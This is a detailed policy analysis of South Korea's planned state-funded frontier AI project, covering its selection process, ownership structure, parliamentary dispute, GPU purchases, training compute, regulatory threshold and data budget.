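Ryu wanted to publish the call as soon as the budget passed. No call appears to have come out by 5 December, but that was only three days after the vote, too soon to count as a delay. The criteria are late, though, as Nam reported that the ministry would publish an outline of them in October. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that companies still did not know how the ministry would choose or what they could expect from taking part, and on 23 October Bae still described the form of the investment as under discussion.

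The ministry has given principles for choosing the developer. It has left the contest open to single firms, consortia and new companies, and it wants start-ups with the necessary technology and staff to have a fair chance against large companies. Choi told reporters that the ministry would not choose a developer merely because it had taken part in the foundation model competition, and that it was looking for the structure that would make the best use of so much money.

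The most delicate question is whether the two finalists should get an advantage. Ryu thought the ministry owed them some consideration because they had entered the competition expecting to benefit from its later stages. He was considering an incentive or some priority in the selection, but did not want it to distort how the state used its resources. He also saw that it could be unfair to a company that had better technology but was outside the competition, according to 이. Nam reports that Ryu said the finalists could choose whether to join the frontier project or concentrate on industrial uses. Since Ryu ruled out automatic participation, he probably meant they could choose whether to apply.

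If the applicants for the frontier project score as closely as the teams did in the competition's August evaluation, a bonus of three points out of a hundred might matter more than any judgement about their plans. The three remaining teams would also have to apply before they knew which of them would receive the bonus. The ministry could reduce these problems by publishing the size of any bonus in the call, or by giving credit for measured results that outside firms could match on the same tests.

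Funding the project with equity adds another stage. According to 안, the project will have to pass a financial review by the Korea Development Bank, a state-owned bank that finances industrial policy. Ryu expected the review to take considerable time because the investment is so large, so the plan to choose a developer in February 2027 and start work in March looks tight. If the ministry publishes the call in mid-December and gives applicants a month, the bank and the expert evaluators will have about four weeks before the results of the competition's third evaluation arrive in mid-February. That would leave two weeks for the final choice and the contracts if work is to begin on 1 March. A choice in February is possible, but companies would then have to negotiate a multi-trillion-won partnership very quickly, or sign an outline agreement and settle the difficult terms later.

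It is unclear how much weight the bank's review will have. A bank that buys shares normally asks what the company is worth, how it will earn money and how the bank can eventually sell its stake. By that standard, a large firm with steady income looks safer than a start-up, even if the start-up has better researchers. But Ryu called the model a national security and strategic asset, and such a model may be worth having even if it never makes a profit. A strict review could therefore conflict with the project's purpose, while a lenient one would do little to protect taxpayers. The call would have to state whether the project's purpose or protecting taxpayers matters more.

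### Grant, existing firm or new company

Bae told the Assembly that the ministry had changed the form of support from a contribution, which is in effect a grant, to equity. Ryu supports equity because it means the public can eventually share in the returns. Whether that happens, and who controls the model, depends on the kind of company the state buys shares in. The trained parameters, or weights, matter most because anyone with a copy and enough GPUs can run the model. The table shows the usual outcome for each kind of company if the contracts contain no special clauses.

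| | Grant | Shares in an existing firm | Special purpose company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the model and its weights | The developer | The firm's board; the state has a shareholder's vote | The new company's board, under an agreement between the state and the firms |
| Losses | The state gets nothing back; the developer loses what it added | All shareholders, including losses from the firm's other businesses | All shareholders, up to what each invested |
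| Return to the public | Taxes and general economic benefits | Dividends and gains on the shares, from everything the firm does | Dividends and gains on the shares, from this project only |

A grant is the quickest way to fund the developer, since the state and the developer don't have to agree on a valuation. But if the model succeeds, the developer's owners keep the profit.

Shares in an existing firm would give the state a claim on that profit, but only as part of everything the firm earns. A shareholder in SK Telecom, for example, depends far more on phone contracts than on the success of one AI model. To invest in LG AI Research, the state would first have to decide which of the LG group's companies to buy shares in. The value of shares in a start-up like Upstage would depend much more on the model's success, but an investment of 4.7 trillion won could make the state its largest shareholder.

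The price would be contentious too. Suppose a firm is really worth 5 trillion won and the state puts in another 4.7 trillion, ignoring private matching funds. The firm is then worth 9.7 trillion, and the state should receive 4.7/9.7, or about 48 percent of the shares. If the two sides instead agree that the firm was worth 10 trillion before the deal, the state receives 4.7/14.7, or about 32 percent. That stake is worth 3.1 trillion won, so the state has in effect made a hidden grant of 1.6 trillion to the other shareholders. A mistake of this size is quite possible, because nobody can observe the true value of an unlisted AI company and valuations of such companies vary widely.

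A special purpose company avoids most of the valuation problem if everyone pays in cash on the same day, because each won buys the same number of shares whoever pays it. The problem returns if a partner wants shares in exchange for an existing model, software or the use of its data centre. Someone then has to value the contribution, and the partner has an incentive to ask for a high price. A special purpose company also has its own accounts, which let the public follow the project separately from its partners' other business.

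The anchor company could also profit from the new company in ways other than dividends. It could charge it high prices for cloud services, get early access to the model, or take back seconded engineers who have learned, at public expense, how to train a frontier model. Some of this is desirable, since the ministry wants the skills to spread through Korean industry. But the shareholders' agreement would need rules on contracts with the anchor company, and the state would need a director with the technical knowledge to enforce them.

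None of the three forms guarantees the access to a capable model that Bae wants. If a foreign buyer took over the developer, or the developer went bankrupt, the state's shares alone might not secure the weights. The ministry could secure them by contract, requiring a copy in a government data centre, a permanent right to run and modify the weights, and a say in any transfer abroad. It could write these terms into a grant as easily as into a share purchase. For Bae's security argument, they matter more than the size of the state's stake.

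### What the state would own

The ministry wants private investors to put in an amount corresponding to the state's, which officials and most reports take to mean an equal amount. In the Assembly, however, People Power Party lawmaker Park Jeong-ha spoke of 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* reports the exchange but gives no breakdown of the 11 trillion and records no objection from Bae to the figure. It may include later investment or loans, but this is a guess.

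The two versions lead to quite different companies. The example below assumes a special purpose company in which everyone pays the same price per share.

| | Equal matching | Figures cited in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| State investment (won) | 4.7 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Private investment (won) | 4.7 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Total (won) | 9.4 trillion | 16 trillion |
| State's share | 50% | 31.25% |
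| State's stake if the company's value halves | 2.35 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| State's stake if the company's value doubles | 9.4 trillion | 10 trillion |

For each won invested, the state gains or loses the same amount in both cases. More private money makes the project larger without making the state's investment safer.

The state's share of the votes would affect who controls the company. With exactly half, the state could block any decision but could not make one alone, so the company would need a way to resolve a deadlock. With 31.25 percent, the state could be outvoted even on fundamental decisions, such as a merger or a change to the articles of association. Korean company law requires two thirds of the votes cast for these decisions, and the private shareholders would together have 68.75 percent. If they invested 11 trillion won, the state would have to invest more than 5.5 trillion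 to be sure of blocking them. Alternatively, it could negotiate a veto over particular matters, such as the sale of the weights, before it invests.

Control also depends heavily on how many private investors there are. Under equal matching, if ten firms split the private half evenly, each would own 5 percent and the state would dominate. In the larger company, an anchor investor that provided 6 of the 11 trillion would own 37.5 percent and have more votes than the state.

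In both examples, the state and the private investors share losses in proportion to their investments. Private investors might instead demand that the state absorb the first losses, as governments sometimes do to attract money to a risky project. Under equal matching, if the company then lost half its value, the private investors would still recover their full 4.7 trillion won and the state would lose its entire investment. The ministry has not announced such a term. But 유's question about what companies would gain from taking part remains unanswered, and this would be one of the easier answers to give because it would cost the state nothing at signing.

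A profit is far from certain. Most of the money would go on GPUs, which lose value quickly as new generations appear. If the company owned them and wrote off 3.85 trillion won in equal parts over five years, it would need 770 billion won a year to cover that cost, before paying for electricity, salaries or a second generation of chips. Ryu aims for a model close to China's best open-weight models, which customers can already download. Korean ministries and banks may pay extra for a domestic model they trust, and the company could rent out GPUs it did not need. Ryu's idea of sharing returns with the public depends on the company making money, but the ministry has not published a business plan or explained how the public would receive its share, for instance through dividends paid into the fund or a later sale of the shares.

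Ryu told Ahn that the ministry had not yet seriously examined whether to allow foreign investment. If the government and private investors contributed equally, Korean investors could perhaps raise the private half themselves, but 11 trillion won would be much harder to raise within Korea. A foreign cloud company or sovereign wealth fund could provide several trillion won. But the project is supposed to reduce Korea's dependence on other countries, and a large foreign shareholder might want board seats, technical information or a share of the computing power.

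A ban on foreign investors would not keep out all foreign money, because big listed Korean companies have foreign shareholders. The ministry would have to decide whether such a company counts as Korean. It would probably do better to limit what investors may control. A foreign fund that owned 5 percent and had no access to the weights would pose less of a risk than a Korean anchor company that was free to sell the weights.

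### The dispute in the National Assembly

Park questioned Bae twice during the Assembly's annual audit of the government. On 6 October he asked who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won through equity, and where and how. He suggested that Bae and a few colleagues had settled the matter inside the ministry, and demanded the meeting records. Bae replied that he had proposed the project himself and had discussed it with the budget authorities and the presidential office. He said that it was still at the stage of developing ideas and that officials had not written up the minutes of some meetings, as 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* reported. When Park asked again for the records, Bae said that he would have to consult the other ministries and the presidential office.

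On 23 October, Park also argued that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could amount to a monopoly privilege for a particular group, and that the search for 11 trillion won could pressure firms to contribute. He complained that the ministry had not handed over even the internal document that proposed the project, or the draft budget it had sent to the budget authorities on 29 May.

Bae denied that the president had ordered the project and said he had not directly heard the president's reaction to it. The ministry had submitted everything it had officially recorded, but some discussions had no minutes. The budget authorities opposed releasing the draft budget because there was no precedent for giving one to the Assembly, although Park's office could inspect it.

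Bae responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that officials had dropped the idea of giving the work to the two finalists. They did so because the project would involve at least ten times as many GPUs as each company gets in the competition, and they expected critics to accuse them of lavishing resources on particular firms. They decided instead to open a new call for applications and to provide funding as equity rather than a grant.

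The open call and the equity requirement answer part of the charge, because they make it harder to pass public money quietly to a favoured company. Under the earlier idea, at most three companies could have received the money, and the ministry's own evaluation would have picked two of them. An open call lets Naver, Kakao, Motif and others compete, and the winner has to give equity in return for the money.

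They do not make the project less concentrated. The first idea involved two developers, while the current one may leave only one, with a similar number of chips. An open contest can justify such a large award if the criteria are clear and do not favour one applicant, but the ministry has not published them. The equity must also be fairly priced, or the winner's other shareholders will receive the hidden grant described in the example above. A special bonus for the finalists would revive part of the plan that Bae said he had dropped. His answer shows that officials recognised the danger of favouritism, but how seriously they took it will only be clear from the terms of the call.

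Park's worry about pressure on firms is harder to judge, and 서 records no direct answer to it. Nobody has produced evidence that officials have pressured a company to invest, and a firm might have good commercial reasons to join. But companies that depend on the ministry for licences, research money or GPUs may find it difficult to refuse an invitation. Private money is a useful sign of confidence only if investors are free to decline. The ministry could make that freedom more credible by having the Korea Development Bank or an outside manager approach investors, and by publishing who had invested and on what terms.

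The missing records matter partly because the ministry sent its draft budget to the budget authorities on 29 May, about two weeks before it finished consulting companies and experts. If the draft contained a single large project, the ministry had at least provisionally decided on it while still asking for advice. If it contained something else, such as more money for the finalists, it would support Bae's account of how the plan changed. The date alone proves nothing, because drafts often change and Bae was still trying to persuade the budget authorities in July. Park's office could settle much of this by reading the draft.

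### The state as shareholder and regulator

Equity also gives the state a financial interest in the developer that a grant does not. The science ministry administers the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, which took effect in January 2026. If the state owned half of a 9.4 trillion won developer, a strict ruling on that company's model could lower the value of the public's shares. Officials might be slower to investigate a safety problem in the model, or quicker to find one in a rival's product. This could happen without bad intentions, because the ministry would also answer to the Assembly for the project's success.

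The same ministry will keep supplying the two finalists with GPUs, even if one becomes a competitor of the company the ministry partly owns. It also promotes the use of Korean models in public services, where it could steer customers towards that company.

Governments that own shares in regulated industries often have one body vote the shares and another enforce the rules. Korea could give the shares to the Korea Development Bank, with instructions to act as a commercial investor, and leave decisions about the model's safety to officials with no part in the investment. The state owns the bank, so the separation would be incomplete, but better than having the same officials do both. The ministry has not announced who would hold the shares or appoint the state's directors.

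## Where the 10,000 GPUs would come from and what they can train

Chips account for 3.85 trillion of the project's 4.7 trillion won, but the ministry has not announced an order or said who would place one. Officials speak of "securing" 10,000 Vera Rubin-class GPUs, which could mean buying or leasing them. The choice depends partly on the project's legal form. If the state pays cash for shares in the developer, the developer will buy or rent the chips, and the state will own any purchased chips only through its stake.

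In 2025 and 2026 the ministry worked through cloud companies, which acquired GPUs with its support, installed them in their own data centres and offered them as a service. *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* (최, 2026) reports that the 2026 round was open to foreign firms. The ministry chose three Korean ones: Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS (the Samsung group's IT services company) and the start-up Elice Group. The same route would be quick for the frontier project, because these companies already have suppliers and server rooms. But the money for the chips would then go to a cloud company, which is hard to reconcile with buying shares in the developer.

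Hyundai Motor Group's new subsidiary, HMG AI Factory, is closer to a special purpose company. It will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other affiliates. A state-backed investment fund approved the financing on 26 November, according to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026). Hyundai affiliates are contributing 224.8 billion won in equity and a public fund 216 billion. The other 1.76 trillion, four fifths of the total, is debt. Lenders are presumably willing to lend so much because Hyundai's affiliates will pay rent. An AI developer without customers has no such income, which may be why the ministry plans to pay for the frontier project's chips with equity.

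### Nvidia's pledge and the delivery dates

At the APEC summit in Gyeongju in October 2025, Nvidia and its Korean partners announced that more than 260,000 GPUs would go to Korea. Up to 50,000 were for the government's programmes, up to 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and 60,000 for Naver. The announcement was a collection of plans, not a single order or a gift. NVIDIA's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution* also lists joint work on mobile networks and a quantum computing research centre.

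The government has since paid for about 13,000 GPUs in 2025 and contracted for 9,704 in 2026. If both rounds count towards its 50,000, about 27,000 remain, so the frontier project's chips would fit within the pledge. The ministry has not said whether those chips are part of it. The pledge does not guarantee a delivery date or a price, and Hyundai did not get its financing for 20,000 GPUs until more than a year after the summit.

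Vera Rubin systems are already shipping. Nvidia announced full production in May 2026, and the server maker Dell delivered its first racks to the American cloud company CoreWeave in June. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 서버 경쟁 막 올랐다…韓도 도입 채비* (한, 2026) reports that Supermicro followed in September and that HPE planned to start in December. But demand is heavy, and Dell alone had $95 billion in unfilled AI server orders at the end of July.

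Judging by two recent orders, the wait for Vera Rubin GPUs is roughly five to twelve months. The Indian company AM Intelligence ordered about 9,000 in August 2026 and wants to switch them on in the first quarter of 2027, as 박 (2026) reported in *인도 데이터센터 회사, 엔비디아 루빈 GPU 9000개 발주*. The Korean ministry chose its cloud companies on 8 June 2026, and their Vera Rubin services are due to start gradually in the first half of 2027. A developer that signed an order in March 2027 would get its chips between late summer 2027 and spring 2028, unless the ministry or a partner had reserved a place in the queue earlier.

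### The GPUs the state already has

Development could still begin in March on older hardware. The ministry plans to start with 7,000 GPUs it has already secured, lease 8,000 more from private owners, and then add the 10,000 new ones, according to 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*. Not all 25,000 should be counted as the frontier developer's, because 장 describes the plan as a way to speed up model development in general and links the leased chips to industry, universities and research institutes.

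| GPUs | Position in early December 2026 | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 from the 2025 round | Bought | Shared among several programmes |
| 7,688 B300, an older type than Vera Rubin | Contracted in June 2026 | Cloud services under the state programme |
| 2,016 Vera Rubin | Contracted in June 2026; service from the first half of 2027 | Cloud services under the state programme |
| About 8,000 | Planned lease | Model development, with industry, universities and institutes |
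| About 2,000 B200, or the equivalent | Planned lease in 2027 | "AI for Everyone", a public chatbot service |
| 10,000 Vera Rubin | Money in the 2027 budget; no order announced | Frontier project |

Adding up the rows would not give a reliable national total, because the ministry has not said which machines make up the 7,000 or whether leased chips might come from companies already in the table. The ministry has also already promised the competition's two finalists about 1,000 GPUs each until the end of 2027. If these come out of the 7,000, that would leave at most about 5,000 of them for the frontier project.

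The Vera Rubin chips from the 2026 round are no substitute either, because they will be split between separate data centres, with 1,008 at Naver Cloud and 1,008 at Samsung SDS. A developer could use one group for experiments and the other for serving users, but the connection between the sites would be too slow for the constant exchange of corrections in an ordinary training run across both.

### What 385 million won per chip pays for

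The budget works out at 385 million won per GPU, far more than other Korean buyers have recently paid per chip.

| Purchase | Total (won) | GPUs | Average per GPU (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, 2025 | 1.5 trillion | about 13,000 | 115 million |
| State, 2026 | 2.08 trillion | 9,704 | 214 million |
| HMG AI Factory | 2.2 trillion | about 20,000 | 110 million |
| Frontier project | 3.85 trillion | 10,000 | 385 million |

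The first and last rows are for different machines. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) gives the figures for both state rounds, and the 2026 round allows a rough check. If its 2,016 Vera Rubin GPUs cost 385 million won each, they took up 776 billion won of the total and left about 170 million won for each of the 7,688 B300s. That is a plausible price for a chip one generation behind, so the frontier budget is not obviously out of line with what the state paid in June. Hyundai's average is much lower, but 도 does not name the GPU model or say how much of the cost the 2.2 trillion covers.

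Memory and storage account for part of the increase, and the ministry told 최 that both had become more expensive. The chip boom that funds the project also raises the price of its servers.

The ministry hasn't published what the 3.85 trillion won covers. Bae told reporters in July that hardware alone would cost about 3.5 trillion, which leaves 350 billion for price rises, installation or operation. That is about enough to pay for several years of electricity for the machines, but probably not to build a data centre as well.

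The exchange rate also matters, because Nvidia's prices are largely in dollars. Bae's 3.5 trillion won was worth $2.37 billion when Lee reported it in July. At the rate Nam used in October, the budgeted 3.85 trillion won was worth about $2.85 billion, 20 percent more. If the won fell back to its July value, the same budget would buy about 850 fewer GPUs.

The Korean budget of 385 million won per GPU can also be compared with rents. 안 reported the ministry's estimate that renting 1,000 current GPUs for six months would cost 40 billion won, or 80 million won per GPU per year. At that rate, the budget would cover almost five years. A current GPU is slower than a Vera Rubin, however, so a lease for the newer type is a better guide. Anthropic has agreed to pay $45 billion, about 62 trillion won, to lease a 460-megawatt Vera Rubin site in West Virginia for six years, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽,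 美 데이터센터 6년 임차…62조원 계약*. At the Indian site's ratio of 9,000 GPUs to 30 megawatts, 460 megawatts would power about 138,000 GPUs. The rent would then be about 75 million won per GPU per year, and the budget would cover about five years.

So for the purchase to pay off, the chips would have to stay useful for about five years, or longer if the budget excludes electricity and buildings. Yang Won-seok, an executive at Dell's Korean branch, told ZDNet Korea that customers are moving to Vera Rubin much faster than to the previous generation. If they move to the next generation as quickly, a developer aiming at the frontier will want new chips well before the five years are up. The developer could still use the old chips to run models for users, but the state would have paid the price of a training cluster for them.

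Renting would also let the developer use more chips over a shorter time. At Anthropic's rate, 3.85 trillion won would rent about 25,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for two years. In practice the number would be lower, since owners charge more for short leases and Korea may not have 25,000 to rent. Renting a cluster abroad would leave Korea with the dependence that Bae wants to end. It seems sensible to buy enough GPUs to run the finished model in Korea and to rent more for training when they are available. The ministry could do this without a larger budget, but it would have to drop the figure of 10,000.

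### Housing and power

An ordinary server rack uses less than 10 kilowatts, while a Vera Rubin rack uses more than 200. Air cannot remove that much heat, so cold liquid has to flow through metal plates on the chips. Naver Cloud is therefore redesigning its server rooms at Gak Sejong, its data centre south of Seoul. 강 (2026) writes in *GPU 1008장 45평에”…네이버클라우드, '베라 루빈'에 맞춰 서버실 다시 짠다* that the company will make direct liquid cooling standard in rooms it builds from 2027. Its 1,008 Vera Rubin GPUs fit in about 150 square metres.

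Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so Naver's order fills 14 racks, and ten such rooms would hold the frontier project's whole cluster. Space is a minor problem compared with power. At the Indian site's ratio of power to GPUs, 10,000 GPUs would need about 33 megawatts. An estimate from 139 racks at 200 kilowatts each gives about 28 megawatts before cooling and losses. At an illustrative price of 180 won per kilowatt-hour, 33 megawatts would cost about 52 billion won a year. That is small compared with the price of the chips, but a site needs its grid connection, transformers and cooling in place before the first rack arrives.

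The National AI Computing Center, the obvious public site, will not be ready in time. A consortium led by Samsung SDS is building it in Haenam, in the far south-west, but had only broken ground by the summer of 2026, and the center was originally planned to open in 2028. It could take over the cluster later, but moving a working cluster would interrupt training for weeks.

Gak Sejong is the strongest candidate site for 2027. NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that Naver planned to expand the Nvidia-based part of the site from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028. The first 55 megawatts would be enough for the frontier project, but Naver also has to supply its own services and cloud customers. The expansion depends on money that was not yet certain in July. The investment company Brookfield had signed a nonbinding agreement for up to $9 billion, and Nvidia's $1 billion depended on Naver securing at least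 that much in committed financing.

Other sites come later. LG CNS, the LG group's IT company, wants to test Vera Rubin equipment in the first half of 2027 and open an 80-megawatt centre in Cheonan in the first half of 2028. GS Holdings plans 1.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity near existing power plants in Donghae, on the east coast, by 2028, according to Edaily. Korea will probably have more than enough capacity by 2028, but the hard part is finding 33 megawatts with liquid cooling in 2027.

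The choice of host could also favour an applicant. A bidder that owned a suitable data centre could promise to begin sooner than a start-up that had to negotiate for one. Naver might be both host and applicant, which would give it an interest in how much a rival paid for space. The ministry could avoid these problems by reserving a site itself and offering it to every applicant on the same terms.

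### How much training the cluster could do

The training capacity of a cluster is

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Training with 16 bits per number is stable but relatively slow. With 8 or 4 bits, the chip handles more numbers at once, but rounding errors can build up and spoil the run. 최 gives 35 quadrillion operations a second for a Vera Rubin GPU without stating the precision. That figure matches Nvidia's specification for 4-bit training. The corresponding figures are 17.5 quadrillion for 8 bits and about 4 quadrillion for 16 bits.

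Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because the whole run stops when a part fails. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. At the same failure rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would stop about every five hours. Meta still reached about 40 percent of peak with 16-bit numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers and, judging from the GPU hours it published, reached about 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. When arithmetic is faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the run, so estimates for lower-precision formats should assume lower utilisation.

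Ninety days have 7.8 million seconds. If all 10,000 chips work on a single run for that long, the results are as follows.

| Number format | Peak per chip (operations per second) | Utilisation | Total in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 40% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 72 days |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 20% | 2.7 × 10^26 | 33 days |
| 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 30% | 4.1 × 10^26 | 22 days |
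| 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 20% | 5.4 × 10^26 | 17 days |

The second row is probably the best estimate for a Korean team in 2027, because developers have several years of experience with 8-bit training and much less with 4-bit. A team that had trouble with the new hardware might do worse than the first row. A reasonable range is therefore 1 to 5 × 10^26, with about 3 × 10^26 in the middle.

If a competing team's 1,000 GPUs are B200s, they can perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days under the same 8-bit assumptions. The frontier cluster would have ten times as many chips but almost forty times the capacity. With 16-bit numbers, it would have only about eighteen times the capacity. Much of the advantage therefore depends on whether the developer can master low-precision training.

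It also exceeds 10^26 operations, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than that, according to Kaplan. For Ryu's goal, the Chinese open-weight models are a closer comparison. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which the Korean cluster could perform in a day. Kimi K2's successors have surely used more, but even thirty times as much would take the cluster only about a month.

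If the ministry's 7,000 existing GPUs are B200s on a single network, they could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. They are probably spread over several data centres, so a single run would get less computing power. Still, a team that started in March 2027 could use them to train a strong first model before any Vera Rubin chips arrived, so the late delivery need not delay the project as much as it might seem.

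The cluster looks small compared with what the leading American companies use. The site Anthropic is leasing would have about fourteen times as many GPUs, and it is one of several. The largest American sites draw around a gigawatt or more, enough to power about 300,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. Korea could match the final training runs of many good models, but not the amount of research behind them.

### Experiments, practice and users

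A developer cannot give all its chips to one training run for long. Its researchers need some of them every day for tests on smaller models, and most of these tests produce nothing useful. If a large run fails after three weeks, the team has to repeat part of it.

Reinforcement learning takes another share. The model has to attempt each task many times, and each attempt is slow because the model writes one token at a time and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each one. Developers run many attempts in parallel to compensate, but they often have to wait for the longest ones to finish. Estimates based only on the number of operations therefore understate the GPU hours this stage takes.

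Serving the public and the government could also easily take a few thousand of the 10,000 chips. Discussing the 2027 budget for "AI for Everyone", a ministry official told 서 that about 2,000 B200s would be enough for ten million people a day. A frontier model would be larger and would spend longer on each answer. If agencies used it for work such as searching software for vulnerabilities, one user could occupy several GPUs for hours.

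If the developer spent half of a year's GPU time on experiments and a quarter on reinforcement learning and serving, the quarter left for the final pretraining run would equal about 90 days of the whole cluster. The table above would then show all the final pretraining the developer could finish in a year. This split is hypothetical, but any realistic one would allow one or two large attempts a year, so a poor decision about data or model structure would waste much of the year's pretraining time.

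### The AI Basic Act threshold

A run of this size would probably bring the developer under the strictest safety rules in Korean law. The AI Basic Act leaves the threshold for cumulative training compute to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. For the rules to apply, the system must also use the most advanced technology and carry a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer of a national frontier model for security work would struggle to argue that the model met neither of these conditions.

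The operator of such a system has to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on both. The Act does not require a licence before training or release. If an operator neglects these duties, the ministry can order it to comply. An operator that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, less than a tenth of the budgeted price of one GPU. For a state-backed company, public criticism or the loss of further investment would be a much stronger incentive than the fine.

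The developer can largely decide whether the model crosses the threshold. The full cluster could reach it in about a month. The word "cumulative" suggests that reinforcement learning and any earlier training of a model the developer builds on would also count, but experiments on other models would not. A developer that followed the Chinese example and trained a smaller model with good methods could stay well below the threshold and still meet Ryu's goal.

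That is a weakness in the rule, because compute has become a poor sign of what a model can do, even though it is easy to measure before the model exists. By Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the Korean threshold, although some of them were among the most capable in the world. The ministry could close the gap for its own project by writing the same duties into the investment contract, regardless of how many operations the training uses. The ministry would also be both part-owner and regulator, so a contractual duty with outside testing would be more convincing than its own judgement that the law did not apply.

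### Dependence on Nvidia

Bae wants a Korean model so that no foreign government can cut off access, but the whole chip budget is for one American company's product. A foreign company can end online access to its model overnight, while a GPU in Sejong keeps working after its maker or the US government stops further sales. South Korea could still lose access to repairs, software updates and, most importantly, the next generation of chips, so it would fall behind slowly.

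Besides selling chips, Nvidia plans to become a shareholder in Naver, and Naver is basing its HyperCLOVA X models on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. If Naver hosted or led the frontier project, these ties might bring the project earlier deliveries and engineering help, but they would also make it harder to switch to another supplier. The ministry, which eliminated Naver from the competition over a component from Alibaba, would also have to decide how much of the Nemotron base an "independent" model may contain.

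Korea has some influence over Nvidia, which needs Korean memory makers about as much as they need Nvidia. Each Vera Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. SK hynix and Samsung Electronics are two of the only three large makers of this memory. SK's partnership with Nvidia covers memory and AI data centres and has a stated value of more than $500 billion, according to Edaily, though that figure describes the scope of a long-term plan, not signed orders.

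South Korea's memory chips help more with getting a good place in the queue for GPUs than with resisting American policy. Private companies own the memory and would lose their largest customers if Seoul withheld the chips, and the tax revenue that pays for the frontier project would shrink. In ordinary commercial negotiations, though, SK or Samsung might get GPUs sooner than a start-up could, which is another advantage for an applicant that partners with one of them.

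In the longer term, Korean-made AI processors could handle some user requests, so the developer could keep more of its Nvidia GPUs for training. Start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design chips mainly for running finished models, which is easier than training because the chips do not have to exchange corrections to the model. These chips would not replace 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in a large training run, since Nvidia's advantage includes the network between its chips and software that researchers have used for years.

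The state is spending far less on this alternative. The 2027 proposal gives a combined 795.6 billion won to AI data centre technology, robots and other physical AI, and semiconductors, about a fifth of what it gives to the frontier project's GPUs. 장 notes that critics objected to earlier GPU budgets because so much of the money went to foreign chip makers and a few large Korean firms. The ministry could answer part of that criticism by requiring the developer to make the finished model run on at least one Korean processor. This would take a modest amount of engineering time, but it would give domestic chip makers a demanding customer and the government a second way to run the model if Nvidia's next generation of chips became hard to get.

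## Where the training data, and the Korean text in it, would come from

The ministry plans to spend 800 billion won on about 1 trillion tokens, or about 800,000 won ($590) per million tokens. According to 장, it had 30 billion won for data in 2026, so the data budget grows about 27-fold while the GPU budget does not quite double. 서 and 강 describe the September proposal as paying for "high-quality" data and mention no minimum share of Korean. The reports on the final budget do not specify one either, since 박 gives a single sum for GPUs, data and talent.

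### What 0.8 won a token could buy

The price of training text varies by a factor of tens of thousands. The table lists some known deals and two assumed prices, converted at 1,350 won to the dollar.

| Kind of text | Approximate price per million tokens (won) | What 800 billion won would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated with an open-weight model, at an assumed $1 per million tokens | 1,350 | 590 trillion tokens |
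| Data from the competition's first round | 9,600 | 83 trillion tokens |
| Reddit posts, licensed to Google for a year | 95,000 | 8 trillion tokens |
| Frontier project | 800,000 | 1 trillion tokens |
| HarperCollins books, licensed for three years | 68 million | 12 billion tokens |
| New text by experts who earn 100,000 won an hour and write 1,000 tokens in that time | 100 million | 8 billion tokens |

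The second row uses the Korean law firm Shin & Kim's figure of 15 billion won for the state's spending on first-round data. The five teams produced about 1.56 trillion tokens with that money, more than the frontier project would get for 53 times as much. Nearly two thirds of those tokens were bulk pretraining text from Upstage, so the average cost is a poor guide to the cost of rarer data. The Reddit row assumes 50 tokens for each of about 17 billion posts and comments. The HarperCollins row assumes 100,000 tokens per book, for which the licensee offered $5,000. A developer that crawls web text itself pays nothing for the text, only for filtering it.

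At 800,000 won per million tokens, the ministry would be paying far too much for web text but too little to buy the whole amount as books or expert writing. A book of 100,000 tokens would bring its publisher 80,000 won, roughly the shop price of four or five copies. The budget makes more sense as an average across materials with very different prices. For example, six billion tokens of expert-written problems and solutions would cost 600 billion won at the assumed rate, leaving about 200,000 won per million for the other 994 billion tokens. That would be enough to license archives on terms like Reddit's and do a lot of data cleaning.

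A remark by Eom Yeol, the ministry's head of AI policy, suggests that part of the trillion will be machine-generated. On 18 November he told a breakfast meeting that Korea should secure basic "seed" data and then amplify it to give developers as much good training data as possible, as 안 (2026) reported in *[K-AI 이노베이터] 엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. Amplifying usually means having a model rewrite a text, turn it into questions and answers, or write new examples in the same style. Eom added that the ministry was still discussing what to support.

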